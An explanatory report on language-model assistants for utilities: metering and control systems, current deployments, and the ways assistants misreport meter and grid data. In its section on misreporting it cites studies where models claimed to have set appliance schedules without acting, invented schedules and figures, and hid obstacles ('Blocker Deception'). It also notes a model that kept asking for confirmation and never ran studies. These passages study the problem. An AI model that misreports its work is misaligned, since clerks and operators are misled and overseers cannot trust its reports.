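# Language-model assistants in smart metering, energy monitoring and grid control: what can go wrong and how to assure them

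## What is a language-model assistant for a utility, and what does it connect to?

A language-model assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions in plain language, and it may call other software to do so. A large language model is a statistical model trained on huge amounts of text, and it writes an answer by predicting one fragment of text after another. ChatGPT is a familiar example of such an assistant. Electricity, gas and water companies now connect these assistants to their own databases and tools. A billing clerk can ask why a household's consumption doubled in March, and a control-room engineer can ask which planned outages affect a particular line, without writing a database query or searching a manual.

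The systems that a utility's assistant connects to mostly determine how useful it is and how much harm it can do. These are the metering system, which measures what each customer uses, and the control system, which keeps the network running.

### From the meter to the bill, and back

A smart metering system, also called advanced metering infrastructure (AMI), consists of the meters, the communications that link them to the utility, and the central software that collects readings and sends commands. An older meter shows a running total, which somebody reads a few times a year. A smart meter also records interval readings, which are the kilowatt-hours used in each fixed period, usually 15, 30 or 60 minutes. A 2-kilowatt heater running for 15 minutes within an interval adds half a kilowatt-hour to that interval's reading.

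Gramegna, Bilenchi and colleagues, in *Integrating Large Language Models into Data-Driven Frameworks for Smart Meter Analytics*, describe how meter readings are collected and shared in Italy. The distribution company, which runs the local wires, installs meters that take a reading every 15 minutes. The meters send their data by radio or over the power line to the distributor's central database. The distributor shares the readings with the retail supplier, a separate company that holds the customer's contract and calculates the bill. The same readings feed the charts on staff dashboards and customer apps.

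Communication delays and disruptions leave some meter readings missing or wrong, which can cause errors in the supplier's billing. Utilities therefore usually check incoming data and fill gaps with estimates before billing, so a figure in the database may be estimated rather than measured.

Commands travel in the opposite direction. When a customer moves out and the supplier wants the electricity off, an employee or a billing program enters the request. The central software matches it to a meter and sends an encrypted command over the communications network. The meter then opens an internal switch and returns a confirmation, though not every meter has such a switch. Other commands trigger an immediate reading, load a new tariff or update the meter's software. A supplier can correct a wrong reading on the next bill, but a wrong disconnection immediately leaves a home without power.

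### The control room and the Purdue levels

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office systems. The main tools in an electricity control room are SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) and the energy management system (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *eGridGPT*). Operators use SCADA to see and control remote equipment. For example, a sensor in a substation measures the current on a line, and a small computer there sends the value to the control room. The operator's instruction to open a circuit breaker goes back the same way. The energy management system uses these measurements to calculate the state of the whole grid and what would happen if a line or a power station failed.

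Engineers often sort this equipment with the Purdue model, which arranges devices and networks by their distance from the physical process. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies.

| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
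| 0 | Field devices: sensors, and actuators that switch or move things | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers, including the remote terminal units in substations | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance load on the spot |
| 2 | Local supervision: SCADA and the operators' screens | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including historians (databases of past measurements) | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
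| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of OT and office data together |

According to CISA, predictive machine learning typically runs at Levels 0 to 3, while language models typically run at Levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the OT network. If the export is one-way, it protects the equipment, because the assistant reads a copy of the data and has no route back.

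The level at which a model runs does not determine what it can affect, though. A utility may well keep its metering software, which can disconnect customers, on the business network. An assistant permitted to send commands through that software would run at Level 4 but could still switch equipment at Level 0.

### Why utilities want these tools

Utilities use language-model assistants partly because they have so much material to handle. A meter that records every 15 minutes produces 96 readings a day, so a distributor with a million such meters takes in 96 million readings daily. Control-room operators also have long documents to search. Choi and colleagues count 1,926 pages in the reliability standards of NERC, the body that sets such rules for the North American grid. Regional standards, technical manuals and company procedures bring the total to several thousand pages, and an operator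 has to find the right passage quickly, sometimes in an emergency.

Alarms also add to operators' workload. Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, puts the alarm floods that operators face at 1,000 an hour and notes that ordinary weather can set off many alarms. Choi and colleagues argue that emergencies have also become more common, citing a rise in NERC's highest level of energy emergency alert, which signals an actual shortage, from 6 in 2017 to 25 in 2023. The trend since then is less clear, at least in the western United States, where CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee* (2026) lists 11 such alerts for 2024 and 6 for 2025.

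Staff time is another consideration. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's high-voltage grid and, as RC West, oversees reliability across much of the West. Owners of power stations and lines must ask before they take equipment out of service. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment arrive each day, and that analysts spend a total of about 40 hours reviewing each day's outages. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells CAISO its outage software, but the workload figures don't look implausible.

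### How an assistant answers a question

A language model has no meter readings inside it. To answer a question about a particular customer it needs a tool call, a structured request from the model to other software such as a database query, a simulation or a device command. Take a clerk who asks how much a certain meter used last week compared with the week before. The steps run roughly like this:

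1. The model receives the question together with a list of available tools, each with a short description and the inputs it needs.
2. The model writes a request for the readings tool, filling in the meter number and the dates.
3. Ordinary software runs the query and returns the numbers, say 212 kilowatt-hours for last week and 187 for the week before.
4. The model now has the numbers in front of it as text. It may call another tool, or it may write the reply: consumption rose by about 13%.

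Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, put the same process into symbols. If *x* is the user's request, *c* the surrounding context (instructions, retrieved documents, earlier conversation) and *z* the collected outputs of the tools, then the candidate reply is

*y* = *H*(*x*, *c*, *z*)

where *H* is the model. The tools supply *z* and nothing else. Everything the user sees comes out of *H*, even when each number in *z* is right. In the example above, the two weekly totals came from the database, but the 13% may have come from a calculator tool or from the model's own text prediction, and the sentence would look the same either way. Rojas and colleagues therefore want a system to report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed a check. Such a check belongs to what engineers can build as a governance layer, ordinary software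 between the model and the utility's systems.

Tools matter a good deal to the quality of an assistant's results. When Rojas and colleagues tested scheduling of electric-car charging, a model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much requested energy undelivered as one that called an optimisation program.

For questions about documents, the software uses a search tool to find passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Larger systems also divide the work among several "agents", each a model with its own instructions and tools.

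*Inside CAISO's Journey to Efficiency and Reliability with AI* (Gopinathan, Thakur and Rahimi, 2025) describes CAISO's outage project, which combines these pieces. A scheduled job starts the review each night, so nobody has to type a question. The agents fetch the next day's outages from a database, search the operating procedures for relevant passages, and collect data from CAISO's market information site. They then prepare a report of missing, mismatched and significant items for the staff. One agent looks for inconsistencies between the free-text notes on an outage request and the equipment details entered with them. Another finds the most similar past outages and uses a language model to identify what differs. This could show a reviewer, for example, that previous outages of the same line always came with a limit on a certain power station and this one does not.

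### Three levels of authority

An assistant's authority level is what it may do with its tools. A read-only assistant only reports data, which is enough to answer the clerk's question about weekly consumption. The worst direct result is a wrong answer, although someone may act on it.

A proposing assistant suggests actions that a person approves. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US government laboratory formerly called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, has designed one for alarms. In Kroposki's example, an operator asks it to look into a disturbance. It offers to restart a communications link, re-run a power-flow calculation and change the output of generators, and the operator answers yes or no to each. The operator sees the same kind of question for re-running a calculation, which does not affect the grid, as for changing generator output, which does.

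An acting assistant carries out the action itself. For example, when a customer pays an overdue bill at midnight, the assistant sees the payment and sends the command that reconnects the meter. The level depends on how the model is set up. The same model could be used in all three examples, and a change of permissions would move it from one level to the next.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

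Nobody has a full count of the language-model assistants that utilities use. When New York's utility regulator ordered companies in September 2026 to file an inventory of their AI uses, it said the real extent "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026). Company statements also tend to group everything under "AI", including the image analysis and load forecasting that utilities have done for years without language models.

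Customer service is probably the most established use. In *Here, at last* (2026), the organisers of DISTRIBUTECH, a February 2026 industry conference, described the AI products then ready for market as limited to easy applications such as chatbots. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to improve customer service, but did not say whether a language model talks to customers or advises them on their energy use.

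Utilities are also adopting general office assistants. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water company, is deploying several hundred licences for Google's Gemini Enterprise. Its finance chief told reporters that the company would use generative AI for first drafts and agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously". That sounds like authority to act, but the company declined to tell Utility Dive which processes it meant. The examples it gave concern financial planning and forecasting rather than switching equipment.

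Pacific Gas and Electric announced in November 2024 that it would install an assistant from the start-up Atomic Canyon at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, to help staff find technical records. The assistant can read the records but not change them, and it has no part in running the reactors.

The leading case for outage coordination is CAISO's project with OATI. In July 2025 the two presented it as a pilot, with a disclaimer that CAISO was evaluating the product and could not endorse it. Staff were then testing four agents one at a time. OATI's Abhi Thakur said in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* that this was because AI systems can hallucinate, meaning that they produce plausible but false statements. CAISO's chief executive still called the project a pilot at the end of the year in *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025). In May 2026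 CAISO told its western members that it was "also testing a new AI tool" to monitor the next day's generating capacity, which matches the first item on the project's 2025 list of uses.

Khuhro, writing after an industry panel later in 2026, describes the system as live in production, including the capacity view. Khuhro reports that it analyses more than 500 outage requests in under eight minutes each night and that human reviewers make the final decisions. The statements can be reconciled, since a tool may go from test to use in a few months, or run on production systems while its users are still evaluating it. CAISO's *California ISO 2026 Year in Review* cautiously lists investment in "artificial intelligence readiness". The system is best described as a proposing assistant in early operational use, though the evidence for that use is the vendor's word. Khuhro gives its speed but no error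 rate, so the difference between eight minutes and the analysts' 40 hours cannot be counted as time saved. Reviewers may not save much time if they have to check every flag and look for what the agents missed.

Two research organisations presented to the same panel. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) presented an architecture in which agents read grid data through a shared standard vocabulary and call conventional power-flow programs. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund, presented a vision of the future control room and a collaboration to develop tools for it. Khuhro counts their work among "three deployments", although by Khuhro's own account neither organisation has an assistant at work in a utility's control room.

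Control-room support in general is still closer to research than to practice. In May 2024, Choi and colleagues proposed eGridGPT, which they called the first research effort to apply large language models to control-room decisions. The assistant would read procedures, suggest actions and test them on a digital twin, a computer model of the network that uses measurements from it to predict what an action would do. A human operator would then decide, because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its suggestions. The team tested a much narrower task, in which a small language model matched equipment names between the grid model that operators use in real time and the one that planners use offline, where the same item often has a different name. A simulation built from the matched data came close to the operators' own version of a past event. Matching names is useful clerical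 work, but the test provides little evidence about how well the assistant would advise operators in an emergency.

Two years later, NLR is developing agents that would let a planner set up and run a grid study by conversation, with human experts reviewing the assumptions and approving the decisions. The laboratory describes them on its page *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, updated in October 2026 (the title is its current label for AI). The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is also funding AI tools to support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

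University prototypes attempt more, because they work on simulated networks. Rojas and colleagues survey several, including GridMind and Grid-Agent. GridMind connects a language model to programs that find the best operating point of a grid and test it against equipment failures. In Grid-Agent, one agent plans a remedy for an overload or a voltage problem and another tests it in isolation. Rojas and colleagues' own GridDebugAgent repaired 17 of 39 cases in which an equipment loss had pushed a network outside its limits, and cut the total number of violations by 52.3%. An operator would welcome some of those repairs, but a success rate below half is far too low to justify letting the agent act alone.

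Meter analytics is the use closest to the customer's bill, and it has the least published testing. Gramegna and colleagues built their assistant with Lutech, an Italian technology company, for the staff of distributors and suppliers. A conversational agent takes the question, a manager agent passes it on, a data agent fetches the readings and a forecasting agent predicts future use. They tested it on 168 hourly readings, one week of data for a single invented customer, with gaps and absurd values deliberately added. A person put five queries to it and scored each reply between 0 and 1. The assistant found all the missing and erroneous values and all the outliers, though it added some unrequested information in one reply. The query it got slightly wrong was the simplest arithmetic in the set, the customer's average daily use, which came out 1 to 2% off. The model was a small one from December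 2024, and a newer one might well do better.

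## How does an assistant come to misreport meter and sensor data?

An error of 1 to 2% in a customer's daily use, like the one Gramegna and colleagues found, would probably harm nobody. Larger errors tend to start before the arithmetic. To answer a question about a customer's electricity use, an assistant must choose the meter and the dates, write a database query, read the units correctly, allow for gaps and estimates in the records, and put the result into a sentence. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a reply that looks as tidy as a correct one.

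### One home on one day

For example, a home uses 12.0 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a day, which its meter records in 48 half-hourly readings. Between six and eight in the evening, the oven and a heater are on, and the four readings are 0.9 kWh each, or 3.6 kWh in total. The other 44 readings add up to 8.4 kWh.

Now suppose the radio link fails for those two hours and the four readings never reach the database. A clerk asks how much the home used that day. The model writes a query that adds up the readings, the database returns 8.4 kWh, and the assistant reports that figure, which is 30% too low. In SQL, the query language most such databases use, a sum automatically skips empty entries, which has the same effect on the total as counting them as zero.

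If the model instead asks for the average reading and multiplies it by 48, each missing reading is counted as the average of the 44 that arrived, about 0.19 kWh, and the total comes to 9.2 kWh. That is still 24% too low, because the missing readings fell when consumption was highest. Both queries look reasonable, and an assistant asked the same question twice could give both totals. A query that also counted the readings would have returned 44 instead of the 48 in a full day.

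The gap affects other answers too. If the customer asks when the home uses most electricity, the assistant will miss the evening peak. If they ask whether a tariff with higher evening prices would suit them, the assistant will make it look cheaper than it is.

Assistants can also confuse units. Kilowatts (kW) measure how fast a home is using energy, and kilowatt-hours (kWh) measure how much it has used. A reading of 0.9 kWh in half an hour means an average of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 kW. An assistant that gives this as "0.9 kW" reports half the home's actual evening demand, and someone choosing a battery on that advice would buy one with half the power needed. The same confusion can make the daily total wrong. If the software treats the kilowatt-hour readings as kilowatts and multiplies each by half an hour, the day's 12.0 kWh becomes 6.0 kWh. If the database holds kilowatts and the software adds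 them up as kilowatt-hours, the total doubles to 24.0 kWh.

The error is a factor of four with 15-minute readings, but there is no error with hourly readings, since 0.9 kWh in an hour is an average of 0.9 kW. Gramegna and colleagues used hourly readings, so their test could not have revealed this mistake.

### Choosing the meter, the dates and the query

A clerk who types "last month" may mean the calendar month or the billing period, and the customer may have two meters. An assistant can ask which period or meter the clerk means, as a careful colleague would, but it may guess instead.

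Shamseldein (2026) measured how often this happens in Grid-Mind, a system that helps engineers assess whether a new power station or large consumer can connect to the network at a given point. Grid-Mind works with simulations instead of meter readings, but it needs the user to give the place, size and type of connection, and users leave these details out. An early version, running on DeepSeek-V3, responded correctly to only 2 of 15 requests that lacked a detail. Its errors included assuming a default value and running the study. Shamseldein then tightened the ordinary code that checks for missing details and asks for them before the model does anything. With the same model, the system then responded correctly to all 15 requests.

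In the full test of 50 scenarios in February 2026, Grid-Mind chose the right tool, or rightly chose none, in 84.0% of cases. It also read the place, size and type correctly wherever the test scored them. Most of the eight failures came from the same code, which asked for confirmation when the request was already complete, so the 84.0% doesn't mean that 16% of users would get a wrong figure. In a small pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o was given eight complete requests but kept asking for confirmation and never ran a study, which avoids false numbers but would soon drive users away.

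Even with the right meter and dates, the model can write a faulty query. Suppose a customer changed tariff during the month, so the tariff table has two rows for that customer. A query that joins the readings to the tariffs without checking the dates will return every reading twice, and 12.0 kWh becomes 24.0. The unit error above gives the same figure, so you can't tell from the total which error occurred.

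Clock changes can also cause errors. In Britain a day normally has 48 half-hours, but it has 46 when the clocks go forward in spring and 50 when they go back in autumn. Software that expects 48 will report two missing readings in spring, and may fill them with estimates for an hour that never happened. In autumn the hour between one and two in the morning occurs twice. If the database labels readings by local time, a routine that deletes duplicates will delete an hour of real usage data.

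A time zone mismatch can shift a day's readings even when the clocks don't change that day. Many databases store universal time, which is an hour behind British time in summer. A query for midnight to midnight in universal time therefore returns readings from 1 a.m. to 1 a.m. the next day in British time. If a home starts charging a car at 7.4 kW at midnight, the first hour's 7.4 kWh is counted on the previous day.

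Even the label on a single reading can mislead, since "18:30" may mark the start or end of a half-hour. Models do make half-hour errors. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, had five models schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger using British half-hourly prices. In one scenario with a 06:30 deadline and no time to spare, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both stated the deadline correctly but set a start time half an hour too late. The twelve days in the study's main comparison fell between 20 April and 20 June, when British clocks don't change, so the study offers no evidence on clock-change days, which have 46 or 50 readings.

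### What the stored number stands for

A query can return exactly what the database holds and still mislead, because the number needs some further fact to make sense of it.

The most common error is reporting an estimated reading as a measured one. Databases usually flag estimates in a separate column, and if the query fetches only the values, the flag never reaches the model. The assistant might then tell a family that they used 12 kWh on a day when they were away on holiday, because the utility's software had filled a gap in the readings with a typical day's usage.

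The rule for filling gaps also affects which homes a summary includes. In *Data and Knowledge–Driven Approach for Energy Profiling in Smart Context-Aware Buildings*, Farrag, Feldman and colleagues started with half-hourly readings for 5,567 London households. They filled up to three missing readings per meter with an average and discarded any meter with more. They would have discarded the home in the example, which has four gaps. The rule is defensible for research, but it means that a statement about "the average household" describes only homes whose meters had a good connection.

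A large customer such as a factory draws too much current for an ordinary meter, so the installer fits a transformer that passes on a small, fixed fraction of it. With a ratio of 200 to 5, the meter registers one-fortieth of the energy, and someone has to multiply the reading by 40. A recorded 250 kWh therefore means 10,000 kWh. If the database has already applied the multiplier and the assistant applies it again, the answer becomes 400,000 kWh. The assistant can't tell from the number alone whether the multiplier has been applied. Gas meters measure volume, so their readings have to be converted to energy. In Britain, a cubic metre of gas contains roughly 11 kWh.

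Homes with solar panels need care with signs. Jonah and colleagues use a balance that holds in every half-hour:

*import* − *export* = *household use* − *solar generation*

If a home imports 6 kWh in a day, exports 9 and generates 14, it uses 6 − 9 + 14 = 11 kWh. A utility's meter records only the import and the export, so an assistant working from those could wrongly report the home's use as 6 kWh (the import), −3 (the net flow) or 15 (the sum of the two, ignoring direction). Weaker models may also struggle with negative numbers themselves. In the scheduling tests, the errors of two open models, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.3, were concentrated on days when the price swung widely and fell below zero, though the swings alone might explain that.

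Data can also be out of date. If meters report overnight and someone asks at noon whether a shop's freezers are running, the assistant has only yesterday's readings. In a control room, the screen often keeps a sensor's last value after the communications link has failed, with a marker to warn the operator. If a tool passes on the value without the marker, the model can't tell that it is old. Grid-Mind had a related fault. It stores earlier studies for reuse, and Shamseldein found the model citing runs from the same conversation as "historical studies", as if they were independent evidence.

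### Invented figures

In all the cases so far, the assistant misused real data. A language model can also produce a figure that isn't based on any data.

Jung (2026), in *Multi-Agent Home Energy Management Assistant*, measured how much this depends on tools. Jung tested versions of an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, using two weeks of readings from one American home with 15 appliances, including a car charger, a pool pump and solar panels. A second model played five kinds of customer, from a confused first-time homeowner to a software engineer, in 225 conversations with each version. Jung counted a figure as accurate if it was within 5% of the true value. GPT-4o marked the results first, and Jung then checked them by hand.

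When the model had only the raw readings in its input, 52.9% of its figures were accurate. It put the home's daily use at "around 30 kWh" when the true figure was 138.6 kWh. An average American home uses about 30 kWh a day, so the model may have supplied a typical value from its training. It estimated one customer's possible savings at about $100 a month, when the data supported $12.84. It ranked the pool pump fifth or sixth among the appliances, when the pump was actually second.

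The accuracy rate rose to 96.0% when the assistant had tools to query the data and do the calculations. (Jung reports 97.5% in the discussion, which is close to the rate for the pooled figures from all the conversations.) With these tools, the assistant gave an average of 7.19 checkable figures per conversation, of which 7.02 were accurate, so a customer would get a wrong one about every six conversations. The average error across all the figures was 74.5%, and since nearly all of them were within 5%, the rest must have been more than ten times too high on average.

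Tools help only if the model calls them. When an engineer asked DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, for the largest load that one point on a test network could take, it answered about 127 megawatts. The tested limit was 3.9 megawatts. The model had access to a tool that would have found this limit but did not use it. Shamseldein later put eight such questions to each of two models with the main safeguards switched off, and both used the tool every time. The fault evidently occurs only some of the time, and eight questions per model are far too few to estimate how often.

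Assistants may also report actions they never took. Jonah and colleagues compared models that called tools by returning the tool's name and inputs in a fixed structure with models that wrote them in ordinary text for software to extract. With the text method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only half of its runs. In 89% of its failures with a single appliance, it called no tool but told the user that it had set the schedule. When no schedule could satisfy a request, the models should have said so, but Qwen-3 made up a schedule in 7 of 12 runs and Llama-3.3 in 6. Claude and Gemini never did.

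Explanations are easier to invent than figures and harder to check. Farrag and colleagues sorted the London households into six groups by electricity use and had GPT-4o describe charts of them. GPT-4o labelled one group "Multi-Generational Households", on the grounds that its evening peaks pointed to large households. But that group was one of the two that used the least electricity, which Farrag and colleagues take as a sign of smaller households. The meter data showed the evening peaks but not how many people lived in the homes.

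### True statements that leave out what matters

An assistant can mislead its reader with a reply that is entirely accurate. Suppose an engineer asks whether the voltage on a street was acceptable last week, and the assistant replies that it averaged 240 volts, well below Britain's upper limit of 253. The week has 336 half-hourly readings. A single reading of 258 volts would exceed the limit but raise the average by only about 0.05 volts, so the engineer would not learn of it from the reply.

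The appliance tests include a similar case. One set of scenarios limited the home's flexible appliances to 9 kW, which a 7.4 kW car charger and a 2.0 kW washing machine exceed if they run together. GPT-4o-mini broke the limit in every run. Its invalid schedules looked cheaper than the best valid one because they ignored the limit. A reply that gave only the saving would have been correct but would have recommended a schedule that the home could not safely run.

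Assistants have omitted data since the early experiments. In *Natural Language Interaction with a Household Electricity Knowledge-based Digital Twin*, Fortuna, Hanžel and Bertalanič (2024) asked four models about a database of household electricity studies, with and without retrieved records. Retrieval made the answers more precise, but the models did not always use all the records they were given. When a question combined location with electricity price, two versions of ChatGPT listed ten studies using the records, while Llama listed eight and Gemini seven. ChatGPT-4o made the opposite error when it described a chart of one home's daily electricity use, reporting an early-morning drop that was not in the chart.

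Retrieval can limit an answer to what the database contains. When ChatGPT-4o was asked which electricity datasets came from the UK, it named three using the retrieved records, because the database held only three. Without those records, it had named six datasets and a data portal, and only one name appeared in both answers. The shorter answer was correct for the database but not for the UK as a whole. The 8.4 kWh in the example is correct in the same limited sense, as the sum of what the database contains.

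Newer models still have the problem, and in one respect it may be worse. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two models scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The accompanying *GPT-6.2 System Card* has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

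The missing file in this test resembles a failed query or a day with no readings, though this was not a utility test and it gives no error rate for meter data. A model that worked around such an obstacle without saying so would leave the clerk with 8.4 kWh and no warning. Gaps inside a table may be worse in practice, because they trigger no error message and the model may not notice them. To catch unnoticed gaps, a utility could have its software count the readings and pass the count to the model, but the model could still leave the count out of its reply.

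### The same question in different words

The wording of a question can change the answer even when the data stay the same. QUBELL, a project at Britain's Energy Demand Research Centre (EDRC), is studying this for household energy advice. EDRC's *Quantifying prevalence of use and biases in energy-related advice* warns that trivial changes in syntax, decimals or tone may alter the output unpredictably, and gives an example of two differing pieces of ChatGPT advice on heating appliances. The team planned to test at least three models on cutting bills, choosing tariffs and shifting energy use to other times, and to publish by mid-2026. The project page still lists only aims, with no error rates.

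Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect an assistant's answers. *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?* (2025), a test of models' advice on home improvements, reports inconsistent answers and warns that one question may bias the reply to a similar but separate one. Billing clerks ask such questions all day, so an assistant that keeps a whole shift in one conversation might carry one customer's dates or tariff over to the next, though none of these studies tested that.

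### What tools and better models fix

Using tools for calculations removes most arithmetic errors and many invented figures, as Jung's results show, but the model must still choose the tool, fill in the inputs and explain the output. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) examines these steps separately for three open models. With brief instructions, Llama-3.3 and GPT-OSS-120B called the right tool in every trial, but only GPT-OSS-120B interpreted the result correctly. With detailed instructions on which inputs to use and how to read the output, all three models answered correctly every time. Developers can write such instructions only if they foresee the kind of question, and they can't always do that.

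Jung's comparison suggests another method for routine questions. When ordinary software prepared a fixed report on the household and the model only had to read from it, 97.8% of the figures were accurate, slightly more than with live tools. The report versions also used far less computing, but they failed when customers asked for the utility's specific rates, which were not in the report. The version with tools could look them up.

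Checks for invented figures can miss some of them. Grid-Mind scans each reply for quantities such as megawatts and adds a warning if it finds any and no calculation tool has run for that reply. If any such tool has run, the scan accepts every number, including those the tool did not produce. Rojas and colleagues' stricter rule requires every reported number to come from a trusted tool.

None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, so some of their error rates are probably out of date. The choice of model mattered in Jonah and colleagues' tests, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 92% of the conflicting demands and Llama-3.3 only 50%. Much also depended on the surrounding software, since Claude did worst of the models with text-based tool calls. The table's rough division of the errors is inferred from how each one arises, because none of these studies compared old and new models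 on the same faulty records.

| Error | Would a better model avoid it? | What the records or software must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meter or period | Often, by asking | A fixed meaning for terms such as "last month" |
| Faulty query | Usually | A clear description of each table |
| kW confused with kWh | Usually, if the units are labelled | The unit and interval length of each column |
| Time zones and clock changes | Often, if told the convention | The time zone, and whether a label marks the start or end |
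| Missing or estimated readings | Only if it can see them | A count of readings, and a flag on each estimate |
| Wrong multiplier or sign | Not by itself | The multiplier, whether it has been applied, and the direction of flow |
| Stale data | Not by itself | The time of the latest reading |
| Invented figures | More often, but not always | A tool result for every figure |
| Omission of the important reading | Uncertain | A rule on which readings a reply must mention |

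Some of the missing context is known only to employees. An experienced clerk may know that one factory's meter has the wrong multiplier on file, or that readings from a certain village always arrive a day late. A model has no access to this knowledge until somebody writes it down.

A model cannot recover four readings that never reached the database and can only report that they are missing. Smart meters generally keep their own copy for some time, so the utility can often collect the readings later. An assistant might then give a total of 8.4 kWh on Tuesday and 12.0 kWh for the same period on Friday, having summed the stored readings correctly both times. The customer will reasonably want to know why the figure changed, and the assistant can explain it only if the database records when each reading arrived.

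## Will the people using it notice its mistakes?

A clerk who reads that a home used 8.4 kWh has no obvious reason to doubt it, because the figure is plausible and nothing in the sentence shows that four readings are missing. Whether the error does any harm depends on whether the clerk checks the readings or just passes the figure on.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People with this bias act on wrong advice, like a clerk who bills for 8.4 kWh because an assistant wrongly gave that figure. They also overlook problems that the system fails to flag. If an assistant lists ten suspicious outage requests and misses an eleventh, a reviewer who looks only at the list will miss it too.

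Operators may also lose situational awareness, an accurate picture of what the network is doing and where it is heading. They build this picture partly by looking through many screens, and a one-paragraph summary lets them skip that. Over months they may lose manual skill too, because people get worse at tasks they no longer practise. Utility Dive reported that New York's regulator had a similar worry when it ordered its inventory of AI uses, citing a risk in utilities' "growing dependency".

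A fluent summary is harder to doubt than a failed display, because a broken screen usually looks broken, while a language model writes equally smooth prose whether or not its data are complete. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that the fluent explanations accompanying a model's advice make it seem more credible. A summary also removes the detail that would expose the error. If a home's readings are missing between six and eight in the evening, a chart of the day would show the gap, but a summary giving only the total of "8.4 kWh" would not.

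### The alarms that stopped in August 2003

The main precedent is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada (The Register, 2004). *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes what happened in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility.

Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled. No more alarms sounded, appeared on the screens or reached the printed log, and the system had no way to warn operators that the alarms had failed. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned to say that a line between the two companies had briefly switched itself off. FirstEnergy had received no alarm for it, and its operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant.

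The computer running the alarm software failed at 14:41 and its backup failed at 14:54. Each failure automatically paged the IT staff, who began repairs without telling the control room. They restarted the main computer at 15:08, saw all its programs running and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm software was still frozen. While both computers were down, the pens on several control-room charts drew a flat line at the last valid value. The investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

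Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and failed. Callers from neighbouring organisations and FirstEnergy's own field staff reported trouble, which surprised the operators because it conflicted with what they believed. A control-room operator told the IT staff about the alarms at 15:42, almost an hour and a half after they had stopped. The uncontrolled cascade of failures began about 24 minutes later.

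FirstEnergy used no language model, but operators who use one could make some of the same mistakes. FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that all was well, and a reader could take a summary that mentions no problems the same way. They also relied on outdated information to reject true reports from outside. An operator might likewise dismiss a call about a problem if an assistant had just said conditions were normal.

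Other parts of the case don't apply to language models. The alarm software went silent, whereas a language model with missing data may produce a false statement. FirstEnergy's failure also left visible clues, including the flat charts and screens that at times took 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three, but a summary written from stale data might leave none. Besides the alarm failure, FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall, and after losing a large generating unit at 13:31 it did not check whether the grid could survive another failure. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and does not count the alarm processor's failure as a cause.

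### What experiments show

No published experiment appears to have tested whether grid operators notice a language model's mistakes. Deploying any AI decision tool in a transmission control room is "still in its infancy", according to Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*. They studied GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT that uses optimisation to suggest several ways of relieving overloaded lines. All eight senior operators who use it took part. They completed the set tasks, some with help, and reported moderate trust in the tool. The three who rated their workload found it minimal. The test included no poor suggestions, so it can't show whether the operators would have caught one.

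Operators can also trust a tool too little. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, gave one experienced power engineer a neural network that recommended fixes for grid problems. The engineer mostly ignored it and did no better with it than without it. The tool identified places by number, whereas operators use substation names, and its suggestions often departed from normal practice. With only one participant, the study is weak evidence, but both complaints seem reasonable.

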